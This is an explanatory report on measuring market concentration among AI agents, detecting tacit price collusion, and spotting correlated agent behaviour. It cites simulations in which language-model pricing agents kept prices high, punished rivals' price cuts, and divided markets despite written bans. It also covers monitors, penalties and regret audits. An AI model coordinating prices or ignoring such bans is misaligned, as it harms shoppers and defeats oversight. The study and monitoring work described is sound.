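The Herfindahl-Hirschman index runs from near 0, for a very large number of tiny parties, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized parties that would produce the same score.

Suppose ten agent identities each make 10% of the appliance sales on a marketplace. Their identifiers show that one operator controls four of them, a second controls three, a third controls two and a fourth controls one. The two largest operators built their agents on one base model and the two smallest on another.

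| Grouped by | Shares | Calculation | Index | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Ten at 10% | 10 × 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Operator | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| Base model | 70%, 30% | 4,900 + 900 | 5,800 | 1.7 |

Grouping by identity measures how much choice shoppers appear to have. A shopper's agent that collected quotes from all ten would seem to have ten competing offers.

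Grouping by operator measures ordinary market power. The operator with 40% of sales can raise the prices of all four of its agents together, and some customers who leave one agent will switch to another of the four. Competition authorities should therefore use this score when they judge a merger or a dominant seller. Combining two parties with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, since (*a* + *b*)<sup>2</sup> = *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup> + 2*ab*. A monitor that misses that two 10% identities share an operator will understate the index by 200 points, so an operator can use false identities to make a market look competitive.

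The 5,800 for base models instead measures common exposure. One faulty update to the larger model could affect agents that make 70% of the sales, and those agents may also tend to make similar choices. The developer might not be able to correct a fault if operators run copies of an openly available model on their own computers. The 5,800 does not measure market power over washing machines, because the developer does not set their price and the two operators that use its model can still undercut each other. The developer may charge a high price for access to the model, but measuring market power in the supply of models requires the developers' shares of model sales.

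Grouping by operator can give a higher score than grouping by base model. If a single operator made every sale but split them equally between two base models, the operator index would be 10,000 and the base-model index 5,000. A monitor should therefore publish both indices together and not treat one as a refinement of the other.

### Choosing the right shares

The index also depends on how the market is defined. Muse placed 53% of agent orders on Forter's network in late November, which contributes 53<sup>2</sup> = 2,809 points to an index of agent brands there. The total must be between 2,809 and 5,018, the score if one rival placed all the other orders. But if agents placed 1% of all orders, Muse's share of the whole market would be about 0.5%, which would add less than one point. The agent-only figure is relevant to the risk that shopping agents fail together, and the whole-market figure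 to Muse's present power over merchants.

Survey figures on suppliers often cannot go into the formula, because many firms use several suppliers and the percentages add up to more than 100. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's, a total of 183%. Squaring and adding these percentages gives 10,475, which is above the maximum of 10,000. Rescaling the four to total 100% gives an index of about 3,100, but this ignores smaller suppliers and counts a bank's brief experiment with one model as much as its heavy use of another. A proper index would need each supplier's share of the work, measured, for example, by the value of the transactions its models handled.

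A published top-three share is easier to use but leaves a wide range of possible values for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The Financial Stability Board reports that the three leading model providers accounted for 44% of the providers that British financial firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. The 2024 index could be as low as 645 if the three had equal shares and every other provider was tiny, or close to 1,936 if one provider had almost all of the 44%. The rise since 2022 is still informative because both surveys measured the same thing.

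### Forty identities in a real auction

The gap between identities and operators can be very large in practice. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared public ledger that grows by adding blocks of transactions. Specialist firms called builders assemble blocks and use software to bid to have them added. Relays pass on the bids and publish them with a persistent identity for each bidder. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 77,684 of these bids from 39 builders over 24 days for *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*.

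To measure concentration, the paper uses a separate record of a single day, with 40 bidding identities. It calculates each identity's share of the top bids, then groups the identities using two existing sets of labels that link builders to operators. The 40 identities belong to 23 operators.

| Grouped by | Parties | Index | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding identity | 40 | 655 | 15.3 |
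| Labelled operator | 23 | 2,277 | 4.4 |
| Labelled operator plus similar bidding | 20 | 2,782 | 3.6 |

Grouping by operator raised the index by 247.5%. The last row also merges bidders whose bids moved closely together after allowing for public information, which brings the increase to 324.5%.

Together, the operator labels cover 24 of 48 builders. They have gaps that more data would not fill, because they identify builders only through winning blocks and so miss any builder that never won. Unlabelled builders count as separate parties, so the true index would be higher if any of them share an operator.

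Similar bidding can't safely replace labels for identifying which identities share an operator. At one threshold, matching by bids correctly linked 95.8% of the pairs that shared an operator and wrongly linked 5.4% of the others. Forty identities form 780 pairs. If 24 of those shared an operator, these rates would produce 23 correct links and about 41 false ones. When Xu and colleagues grouped builders by behaviour alone, the index rose by 63% to 189%, depending only on how the software broke ties. At a stricter threshold, the method split one operator's five identities and merged two operators that had separate labels.

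These measurements cover top bids rather than blocks that builders sold, and the bidders do not run language models. Multiplying another market's index by 3.5 to correct for hidden operators would be a mistake. A marketplace could calculate the index directly if it required each agent to name its operator and checked the answers.

### Making figures comparable across countries

National figures will not be comparable until countries agree on what an agent is. Financial authorities don't yet share even a definition of AI, and the Financial Stability Board calls agentic AI "a less formalised concept". Suppose that in each of two countries, fixed rules such as "always charge $1 less than the cheapest rival" set the price in 30% of online sales, and AI agents set it in another 5%. If one country counts both and the other excludes fixed rules, the first will report 35% and the second 5%.

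A written definition would need worked examples of difficult cases, such as an assistant that fills a basket but leaves the final click to the shopper, or software that reorders detergent every month. Statistical agencies could also collect data on borderline categories separately, so that a country could use a broader definition for its own purposes and still publish the narrower figure for comparison.

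Countries also need a rule for counting transactions that cross borders. A shopper in France might use an American company's agent to buy from a German merchant. If all three countries count the sale, their combined total will include it three times. One solution is to assign purchases to the shopper's country and sales to the merchant's, and never add the two together. Concentration figures also need shared reference lists that give each operator and base model the same name everywhere and link modified models to the originals.

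Using one questionnaire in several countries removes some of the differences. Yotzov and colleagues did this with executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. A short questionnaire works best. Authorities that answered a survey by the Financial Stability Board recommended asking only a few high-value questions, and one credited simple questions for a very high response rate to a voluntary survey.

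Definitions will have to change as agents change, and statistical agencies can prepare by asking the old and new questions at the same time. The Census Bureau received about 20,000 responses to each survey in late 2025. If it had given half the businesses the old wording and half the new wording that November, it could have estimated the effect of the change to within about one percentage point, and analysts could have joined the data from before and after it into one series.

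## Detecting coordinated prices

A market split equally among ten independent operators would look competitive on the Herfindahl index even if they kept their prices high together. To detect this, a monitor has to compare actual prices with the competitive price, which is what the operators would charge if none of them coordinated. It then has to find the cause of any gap, since coordination is not the only possible cause.

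### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppose two retailers each pay $540 for a washing machine. At the competitive price of $640, each sells 105 machines a week and makes a profit of $10,500. If both charge $670, each sells 100 and makes $13,000. Both would prefer the higher price, but each has a reason to undercut the other, because a retailer that drops to $640 while its rival stays at $670 sells 160 machines and makes $16,000.

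The price cut brings in an extra $3,000 a week until the rival reacts. Once the rival matches it, each retailer makes $10,500 a week, $2,500 less than at $670. If prices recover after one week of matching, the retailer that made the cut is $500 better off. If they stay low for two weeks, it is $2,000 worse off. Two pricing agents that have each learned to expect a long reaction will leave the price at $670 without exchanging messages, which economists call tacit collusion.

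Software can make a high price easier to sustain because a rival that detects a price cut quickly leaves little time to profit from it, as Clark and Ershov explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). If the rival's agent matches the cut within an hour, the first retailer gains only about $18 in that time, then loses about $360 for every day that prices stay low.

### An index from competition to monopoly

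Researchers usually report how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

Δ = (π − π<sup>N</sup>) / (π<sup>M</sup> − π<sup>N</sup>).

Here π is the average profit per firm, π<sup>N</sup> is the profit per firm under competition, and π<sup>M</sup> is what each firm would earn if a single owner set every price to maximise the firms' combined profit. The index is 0 when firms earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as they would under a single owner. If a single owner could make $15,500 a week from each shop, the two retailers charging $670 would score (13,000 − 10,500) / (15,500 − 10,500) = 0.5.

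The index is only as accurate as its two benchmarks. Researchers can calculate them exactly in a simulation, but anyone monitoring a real market has to estimate them from data on costs and demand. If the competitive profit were really $12,000, the same two retailers would score only 0.29.

Profits also approach the monopoly level faster than prices do. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) uses the standard simulated market for these experiments, in which a product costs 1 to supply. With two firms, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. At 1.70, roughly halfway between, the firms already earn 71% of the extra profit they would gain by moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

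### Simulations with learning programs

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran the founding simulation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries one at random, and updates the table with the result. Each program could choose among 15 prices and had a record of every firm's price from the previous period. The programs started with no information about the market and could communicate only through prices.

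The index averaged between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the speed of learning and the amount of experimenting the researchers chose. In the case they studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Early experiments with human sellers almost never produced tacit collusion among four or more, though some later ones did. When one firm's costs were half the other's, the index was still 0.76.

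The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price in response, and in most cases prices returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish a cut, priced close to the competitive level. These results are good evidence that punishment kept the prices high.

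Learning took about 850,000 periods on average with mid-range settings. A retailer that changed its price every ten minutes would need 16 years to complete that many periods, although prices began to rise much sooner.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for a similar effect in a real market. Germany has public records of petrol stations' prices, and AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Nobody had a list of the stations that used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from four measures of behaviour:

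- how often a station changed its price each day
- how fast it responded to competitors
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather.

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, because a brand's head office may subsidise new technology for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station.

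Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station adopted, compared with markets where none did. Margins did not rise for stations without local rivals, or in small markets where only some stations adopted. Better demand forecasts should have raised margins for stations without rivals too, so this pattern suggests the software weakened competition. Where every station had adopted, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase.

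A 15% rise in margins can mean a small rise in price. A station that earns 10 cents on a litre sold at €1.50 would charge 1.5 cents more, a 1% increase. A monitor without cost data could easily mistake that for the effect of a change in the price of oil.

The study's data did not show whether neighbouring stations used the same software. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software petrol stations use, because rivals that share a supplier raise different policy questions from rivals whose separate programs learn to coordinate.

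### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without the long training that Q-learning needs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the standard simulated market for 300 periods, or 50 hours at one price every ten minutes. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention cooperation or say that the competitor was a program.

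The researchers ran 21 sessions with each of two prompts. The first repeated the profit goal, and the second included a statement that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. Nothing in that prompt refers to coordination, so checking agents' instructions is not enough to detect coordinated prices.

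To look for a cause, the researchers rewound sessions to an early period and replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This suggests the expectation of retaliation helped keep prices up, as in the example of the two retailers.

Results with a later model are mixed. In an August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that their findings also hold with GPT-5.2. But in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) used a similar set-up with shorter sessions and found cartel-like prices in only two of eight GPT-5.2 sessions. Average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance. Prices in two sessions were still falling at the end, so the shorter sessions may explain part of the disagreement.

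It is also unclear how much adding sellers or mixing models reduces collusion. Lee and Park tested nine models, and all three proprietary ones earned more than the competitive profit with both two and three firms. But *AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, reports that Keppo and colleagues found larger and more varied groups of agents less likely to collude.

### Would a rival punish a price cut?

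Sellers can also charge high prices by mistake. In one of Tran and Yu's tests, a small untrained language model ignored its rival's price cuts and priced so far above the monopoly level that it earned only 13% of the competitive profit. In another test, the researchers multiplied all money amounts by ten, which gives a seller no reason to charge relatively more or less, but six of seven untrained set-ups moved closer to or further from the competitive price.

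The remedy for high prices depends on their cause. If an agent has misjudged the market, its owner can earn more by correcting it, and a rival can win customers by undercutting it. But if rivals punish price cuts, a better-informed agent would still have a reason to keep its price high.

Tran and Yu test for punishment by copying a running simulated market, including the agents' memories and future random draws. In one copy they force an agent to cut its price for a single period, and leave the other alone. Any later difference between the copies comes from the cut, apart from some noise when a model's developer does not let researchers fully control the model's randomness.

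A seller that cares only about today's profit will usually lower its price somewhat when a competitor does, so a rival's price cut is not always a punishment. In this market, such a seller would match 29% to 44% of the cut, so if our two retailers were charging $670 and one cut its price by $67, the other would lower its price by about $20 to $30. Tran and Yu look for a larger response and check whether the cut loses money.

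The test can distinguish agents that charge identical prices. The researchers trained copies of one small model in two ways, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged twice their cost and scored 0.96 on the profit index.

- The first agent had trained against a rival that always copied its last price. It had learned to keep its price high but never to punish. When the researchers forced a 10% cut, its copy did not react, and the cut was profitable.
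- The second agent had trained against a rival that kept undercutting it. It had learned to match cuts. Its copy followed the 10% cut in full, and the cut lost money.

Only the second pair was enforcing high prices, and its enforcement was weak. Price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, while cuts of 20% lost money. Only four of nine repetitions of this training produced a pair that enforced high prices. A competitor could have broken up the first pair just by offering a lower price, but a monitor with only price and profit data could not have told the two pairs apart.

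An outsider can't copy a live market in this way, because the rival's agent belongs to someone else. An auditor could build a replica, or a retailer could cut its price in some real markets and compare them with similar ones where it didn't. The test in real markets would give less precise results, and the retailer would bear the cost of the cuts.

### Evidence from prices, choices and reasoning

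Prices are the easiest evidence to collect. A screen is a statistical test that flags markets or firms for investigation, for instance when margins rise without a change in costs or rivals' prices stop varying. A screen should use the prices customers paid. In the washing-machine sale, the merchant listed the machine at $690 and sold it for $640, so a screen based on listings would have overstated the price by $50.

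Prices that move together are weak evidence that agents are punishing each other. Fish and colleagues found that an agent tended to charge more after its rival had charged more, and less after its rival had charged less, which fits a pattern of rewards and punishments. Tran and Yu found the same statistical pattern in an agent whose only goal was to maximise current profit, so it had no reason to punish anyone. Shared costs or a shared base model can also make agents' prices move together.

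An auditor can learn more from an agent's own choices. Regret, in the technical sense, is the profit an agent gave up by not using the best single price throughout, taking its rivals' actual prices as fixed. If an agent charged *p*<sub>t</sub> in period *t* while its rival charged *r*<sub>t</sub>, and π is its profit at those prices, then

regret = max<sub>p</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> π(*p*, *r*<sub>t</sub>) − Σ<sub>t</sub> π(*p*<sub>t</sub>, *r*<sub>t</sub>).

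A retailer and its rival both charged $670 for ten weeks, and the retailer made $130,000. If it had charged $640 and the rival had not reacted, it would have made $160,000, so its regret was at least $30,000. At the competitive price its regret would have been zero. Tran and Yu mention two proposals to use regret to audit for collusion, from Hartline and colleagues in 2024 and Nakamura and colleagues in 2026.

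An auditor can calculate regret for one agent without seeing its competitors' internal records. A good log would contain the agent's prices and costs and the rival prices it read. But no log can show how many machines the agent would have sold at a price it never charged, so the auditor has to estimate that number. If the auditor estimates that the agent would have sold 130 machines a week at $640, rather than 160, the apparent gain from undercutting disappears.

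High regret does not prove coordination, because an incompetent agent also gives up profit. Calvano and colleagues calculated that, allowing for the rival's reactions, a program could have earned only about 0.2% more on average. Coordinating agents therefore appear to waste profit when an auditor treats rivals' prices as fixed, but not when the auditor allows for retaliation. An agent that misjudges the market would do badly on both measures. The second calculation requires knowing how the rival would react, which researchers know in a simulation but an auditor would have to estimate.

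Low regret does not prove that a market is competitive either. If one retailer's agent always charged $670, the other's most profitable price might be $652. The second agent would have no regret, but its customers would pay $12 more than the competitive price. An audit has to cover every large seller to find the one responsible for the higher prices.

Agents' written reasoning can suggest what to investigate, but, as Lee and Park conclude, it is unreliable when used alone.

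### Most alarms can be false

Even an accurate screen can raise mostly false alarms if coordination is rare. Suppose an authority screens 1,000 markets, 20 of which have coordinated prices. The screen flags 80% of those 20 and 5% of the other 980. It therefore misses four markets with coordinated prices and raises 16 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged markets have coordinated prices.

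| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Wrongly flags 1% instead of 5% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 200 coordinating markets instead of 20 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Flagged markets must also fail a second, equally accurate test | 13 | 2 | 84% |

Adding a second test sharply reduces false alarms but misses three more of the coordinating markets. The last row, however, is calculated on the assumption that the two tests' errors are independent. If a steel shortage pushes up all washing-machine prices, two tests based on prices could both raise a false alarm. A regret-based audit that uses the retailers' actual costs would be a better second test because it draws on different evidence.

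Repeated screening creates more false alarms. If the authority ran the original screen every month and errors were independent from month to month, about 450 of the 980 innocent markets would trigger at least one alarm within a year. Requiring three alarms in 12 months would reduce that number to about 19. In practice, a market with an unusual but innocent pattern will probably trigger the screen repeatedly, so the authority should also record why it cleared a market.

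The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. A request for cost records is a modest burden on a retailer, but an automatic fine could punish it for competing.

### Do monitoring and penalties reduce coordination?

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested automatic penalties in a simulation. Two agents each ran a firm that sold the same two products. The agents chose how much to produce, and total output determined the prices. The researchers mainly looked for market division, in which each firm takes over one product and leaves the other to its rival.

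The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules, using six combinations of language models. Under the first, the agents just maximised profit. Under the second, their prompts also banned collusion. Under the third, software checked their output for signs of coordination and responded with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension. A firm that changed its behaviour could regain good standing.

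The researchers scored each run from 0, for no evidence of market division, to 4, for severe division.

| Rules | Average score | Runs with severe division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring with penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Monitoring with penalties reduced the average score for all six combinations of models. The written ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents had a higher average score with the ban than without it. Pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model, which is further evidence against relying on a variety of models to prevent coordination.

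The threat of penalties alone did not stop the agents. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines.

The scores may also exaggerate the benefit to customers. They measured how concentrated and specialised production was, and the software penalised some of the same signs. An agent could therefore improve its score by producing a little of both products without competing much harder. Combined profits fell by 16%, but fines may account for some of that drop. The experiment shows that agents respond to monitored penalties, but not how much lower prices would be in a real market.

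According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, penalties remove the incentive to collude if *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the chance that monitoring leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected size of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. Our two retailers each make an extra $2,500 a week at $670. If the monitor penalises coordination in 80% of weeks, a fine of $3,125 is enough. If it does so in only 10% of weeks, the fine has to be $25,000, and a 5% rate of false alarms would then cost an innocent retailer an average of $1,250 a week.

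### What authorities can detect and prosecute

The CMA says it is screening for algorithmic collusion, using machine learning and AI agents alongside older methods. It treats the results as one part of the evidence, not as a substitute for legal and economic analysis. It gives no figures for how often its screens are right, so outsiders cannot judge how many false alarms they produce.

Drawing on work by the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, the CMA distinguishes four ways algorithms can be involved in collusion. They differ greatly in how easily the law can be applied to them.

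| Situation | Position in the UK |
|---|---|
| Rivals agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement | Clearly illegal |
| Rivals exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm or data service | Can be illegal, even if the rivals never contact each other directly |
| Each firm uses software that predictably follows rivals' prices and punishes cuts | Illegal if it amounts to an agreement or "concerted practice" |
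| AI systems learn to coordinate although nobody intended it | The hardest to fit into a law about agreements |

In 2016 the CMA dealt with the most straightforward kind of case, finding that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to keep to the agreement. Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026) reports that the CMA is now investigating Hilton, IHG and Marriott over suspected sharing of sensitive information through a hotel data service. As of April 2026, the CMA had not decided whether it had enough evidence to bring formal allegations.

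The CMA also relies on people to report cartels. It offers rewards of up to £250,000 for information about them, and its updated leniency policy covers firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. These incentives work only if somebody knows what happened, and there may be no such employee if two agents began to coordinate without being told to.

US prosecutors also look for an agreement. In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Glad set out the Justice Department's approach to criminal cases. According to Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code*, cases that involve algorithms carry the same burden of proof as ordinary cartel cases, so prosecutors must show beyond reasonable doubt that competitors agreed. Epstein Becker Green's *Remarks Provide DOJ Viewpoint on Algorithmic Collusion and Possible Criminal Liability* describes one type of evidence that could support a case.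 Prosecutors might show that rivals took part in a pricing service with a shared understanding that it would use their confidential data to set each other's prices.

The Justice Department has recently relied on civil law against shared pricing software. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* reports that the department settled in November 2025 with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement bars the company's pricing tool from using detailed, real-time pricing data. Such a rule addresses a shared service, but it would not have affected the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment, which received only each other's prices and their own results.

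Clark and Ershov point out that in most countries a firm breaks no competition law by adopting pricing software on its own initiative, even if prices then rise. The UK can partly address this gap, because the CMA can investigate a whole market and order remedies without proving that firms reached an agreement. In such an investigation, the results of a forced price cut or a regret-based audit could serve as evidence even if no firm had broken the law.

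Some economists want the law to prohibit particular pricing rules, such as one that punishes a rival's price cut, instead of requiring proof of an agreement. An investigator can find such a rule in conventional software by reading the code, and in a Q-learning program by examining its table. A language model has no equivalent code or table to inspect, so the investigator would have to infer the rule from how the agent behaves when a rival cuts its price.

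## Detecting correlated behaviour and halting cascades

Pricing agents that punish each other's price cuts have prices that move together because each agent reacts to the other. Agents can also act alike without a strategy of this kind. Suppose 3,000 shopping agents stop buying the same washing machine on the same afternoon. The maker loses those sales and rival machines may sell out, whether or not the agents had a good reason. A monitor has to find out why they stopped before deciding whether to step in.

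### Three reasons agents act alike

The agents may have reacted to the same news, such as a safety recall. They may share a base model that began misreading the machine's noise rating after an overnight update. Or they may have imitated one another, with a few switching to a rival machine, which then climbed the marketplace's list of popular purchases and drew in other agents that followed the list.

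| Cause | Pattern in the records | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Common news | Agents on every base model react soon after publication | Check the news and correct it if it is false |
| Common base model | Agents on one model change together, often after an update | Ask the developer to reverse the update |
| Imitation | The change spreads gradually to agents that can see others' choices | Remove the copied example or warn the agents |

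Shoppers would want their agents to avoid a recalled machine, but news of a recall may be false. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and automated trading helped push US share prices down for a few minutes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), an audit of experimental trading agents, warns that agents could similarly start a crash by selling in response to one fake headline.

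### Measuring residual correlation

A monitor can separate common news from the other two causes by first removing the effect of public information. The correlation that remains between two agents' decisions is called residual correlation.

Suppose two agents each buy five washing machines at times when the average asking price is between $600 and $680. Both agents have usually paid $20 less than the average in the past, so the monitor predicts that they will do so again. An agent's residual is the difference between the price it paid and the predicted price.

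| Average asking price | Expected payment | A paid | A's residual | B paid | B's residual | Product of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $580 | $584 | +4 | $580 | 0 | 0 |
| $620 | $600 | $598 | −2 | $603 | +3 | −6 |
| $640 | $620 | $616 | −4 | $618 | −2 | +8 |
| $660 | $640 | $638 | −2 | $635 | −5 | +10 |
| $680 | $660 | $664 | +4 | $664 | +4 | +16 |

Each agent's residuals average zero, so the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the two sums of squares:

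*r* = 28 / √(56 × 54) ≈ 0.51.

The two agents' prices have a correlation of 0.99, but nearly all of that comes from both agents following the asking price. The residual correlation of 0.51 suggests some further link, although two unrelated agents would often have a correlation that high by chance over only five purchases.

The result also depends on what the monitor counts as public information. If a discount code was available on two of the five days but was missing from the monitor's data, both agents would have paid less than expected on those days, which would look like a shared model or imitation.

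### Twenty models in an auction

In an experiment published in July 2026, Xu and colleagues measured how much of this correlation comes from a shared base model. They set up three agents with different prompts on each of 20 language models from 19 developers. All 60 agents bid in 200 rounds of simulated auctions. They then compared the 60 pairs of agents that shared a model with the 1,710 pairs that did not.

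| Public information removed | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the six features of each order | 0.110 | 0.023 |
| All six features | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| All six, with a more flexible formula tested on fresh data | 0.053 | 0.0001 |

Controlling for everything the agents could see removed about half of the same-model correlation in the first row. The remaining correlation of 0.053 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.030 to 0.078, so it is probably not due to chance. It varied widely, from −0.05 for one developer's models to 0.17 for another's.

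A correlation of 0.053 is too small to detect in a single pair, because over 200 rounds chance typically produces values of about 0.07 in either direction. It can still matter in a large population. In the earlier example of 10,000 buying agents with individual errors of typically $50, a correlation of 0.053 would put the average off by about $11.50 instead of 50 cents. Dividing the agents equally among four unrelated models would reduce that to about $6.

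The correlation depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The figures in the table are for a temperature of 0.3. At 1.0 and above, the same-model correlation was indistinguishable from zero. However, the agents' bids also became more scattered as the temperature rose, and a shopper may not want an agent that chooses more randomly.

Different models can also make correlated errors. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Spiro in which the forecasting errors of three independently developed models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.78. Xu and colleagues suggest that forecasts have a correct answer that all competent models approach, while bidding leaves more room for each model's own strategy. Finding the quietest machine under $650 may be more like forecasting than bidding. If so, a mix of models would protect shoppers less than the auction result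 suggests.

### How alike ordinary bidders already are

In a real market, a monitor that flags every pair of agents whose residual correlation is clearly above zero could flag most of the honest participants. Xu and colleagues also calculated residual correlations for the Ethereum block builders whose bids they used to measure concentration. For these builders, a screen would need a threshold of between 0.50 and 0.81 to flag no more than 5% of ordinary pairs.

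The researchers calculated the upper figure after removing pairs known to share an operator. For the lower figure, 0.50, they also removed pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same moment, assuming that these shared infrastructure. If some of those pairs were real competitors, 0.50 is too low.

More data would not solve the problem. For 55 pairs of bidders with long shared records, the researchers analysed thirty times as many auctions. The correlation expected by chance alone fell from 0.153 to 0.028, but the correlation exceeded by the top 5% of pairs only fell from 0.910 to 0.893, because these bidders really did behave alike. Five pairs bid almost identically, with correlations as high as 0.992. Both bidders in each of these pairs belonged to the same operator, which is legal.

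A marketplace for appliances could need a very different threshold, and its operator would have to measure how alike ordinary participants are before choosing one. Even then, screening individual pairs would miss an effect of 0.053.

I think a monitor would do better to compare averages. It could check whether agents on the same base model behave more alike than agents on different ones, as the auction experiment did, or whether agents began to behave more alike after a model update. Both comparisons require logs that include each agent's base model and version.

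### The indicators regulators can use now

Financial regulators have the same concern about banks and funds that use similar AI. The Financial Stability Board suggests three kinds of indicator:

- how many institutions use each popular pre-trained model, or models with similar features or training data
- statistical links between the adoption of AI for a particular purpose and how much prices swing or move together
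- how much autonomy AI systems have in important markets.

All three are proxies. The Board says that direct indicators, such as a measure of interactions between AI models or the results of stress tests, "are not currently available". Few of the authorities it surveyed collect any data on AI-related market correlations. In October 2025 it found little evidence that such correlations had affected markets.

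The first indicator is the easiest to collect, but it may not predict the harm regulators fear most. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a stock market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings. For a very large number of clients, the number of effectively independent decision-makers is

*N* = 1 / {(1 − *h*)[ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*]}.

Here *H* is the Herfindahl index of model providers on a scale from 0 to 1, ρ is the share of the models' variation that is common to all of them, and *h* is the share of the agents' variation that comes from each client's circumstances. Current chatbot use gives *H* = 0.66. With ρ = 0.48 and *h* = 0.4, millions of clients then amount to about two independent investors. With very many equally popular models, they would amount to 3.5. If ρ were zero, as the auction experiment suggests for bidding, adding models could raise the number of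 independent investors without limit.

In the simulation, greater concentration among providers did not increase market-wide selling, because the agents' shared opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. Market-wide selling came from automatic rules, such as "sell when prices become volatile", that many agents followed at the same time. Across 240 simulated economies, Kohli found that provider concentration did not predict severe selling, whereas an index built from the agents' total trading, market returns and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation.

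This is one simulation, and its results depend on the rules Kohli gave the agents. But shopping agents could have a similar problem. If 10,000 shoppers tell their agents to buy a machine when it drops below $600, the agents will all order at once, whichever models they use. This risk would show up in a count of standing instructions near each price, but not in a register of base models.

### What outages reveal

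The Board cites research on ChatGPT outages as an early example of how to study AI's effect on markets. An outage is a natural experiment. It removes the tool from many people at a time unrelated to market conditions, so researchers can compare trading with and without it.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that share trading fell during generative AI outages, especially for companies that had just released news. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts the drop at about 6% on the New York Stock Exchange during eight major outages between February and August 2023. Prices also varied less during the outages.

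*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines whether ChatGPT makes investors act alike. It uses 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US trading hours. For each share, it compares every five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. During outages, trading volume among retail investors (members of the public) fell by 5.6%. A single common factor explained 17.0% of the movement in share prices at normal times and 11.4% during outages. Company-specific volatility fell by 12.1%, while market-wide volatility fell by 27.5%.

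This pattern fits the idea that ChatGPT gives many investors similar opinions. Trading volume showed no significant change when He tested the data as if each outage had happened a day earlier, which makes a flaw in the method less likely.

The two studies reach different conclusions about ChatGPT's effect. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it helps investors use information and makes prices more accurate in the long run. In the other study, when ChatGPT was available, heavy retail selling was followed by a brief fall in price and then a recovery over several days, which suggests overreaction. Both conclusions could be right if ChatGPT helps some investors and misleads others.

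Neither study shows what investors asked ChatGPT or what it told them. One of them lacked records of individual accounts, and some investors probably switched to another AI tool during outages, so the full effect of AI may be larger. The investors were also people taking advice, not agents placing orders. An outage makes trades less alike, but it also reduces AI-assisted trading, so some of the drop in volatility may come from people trading less.

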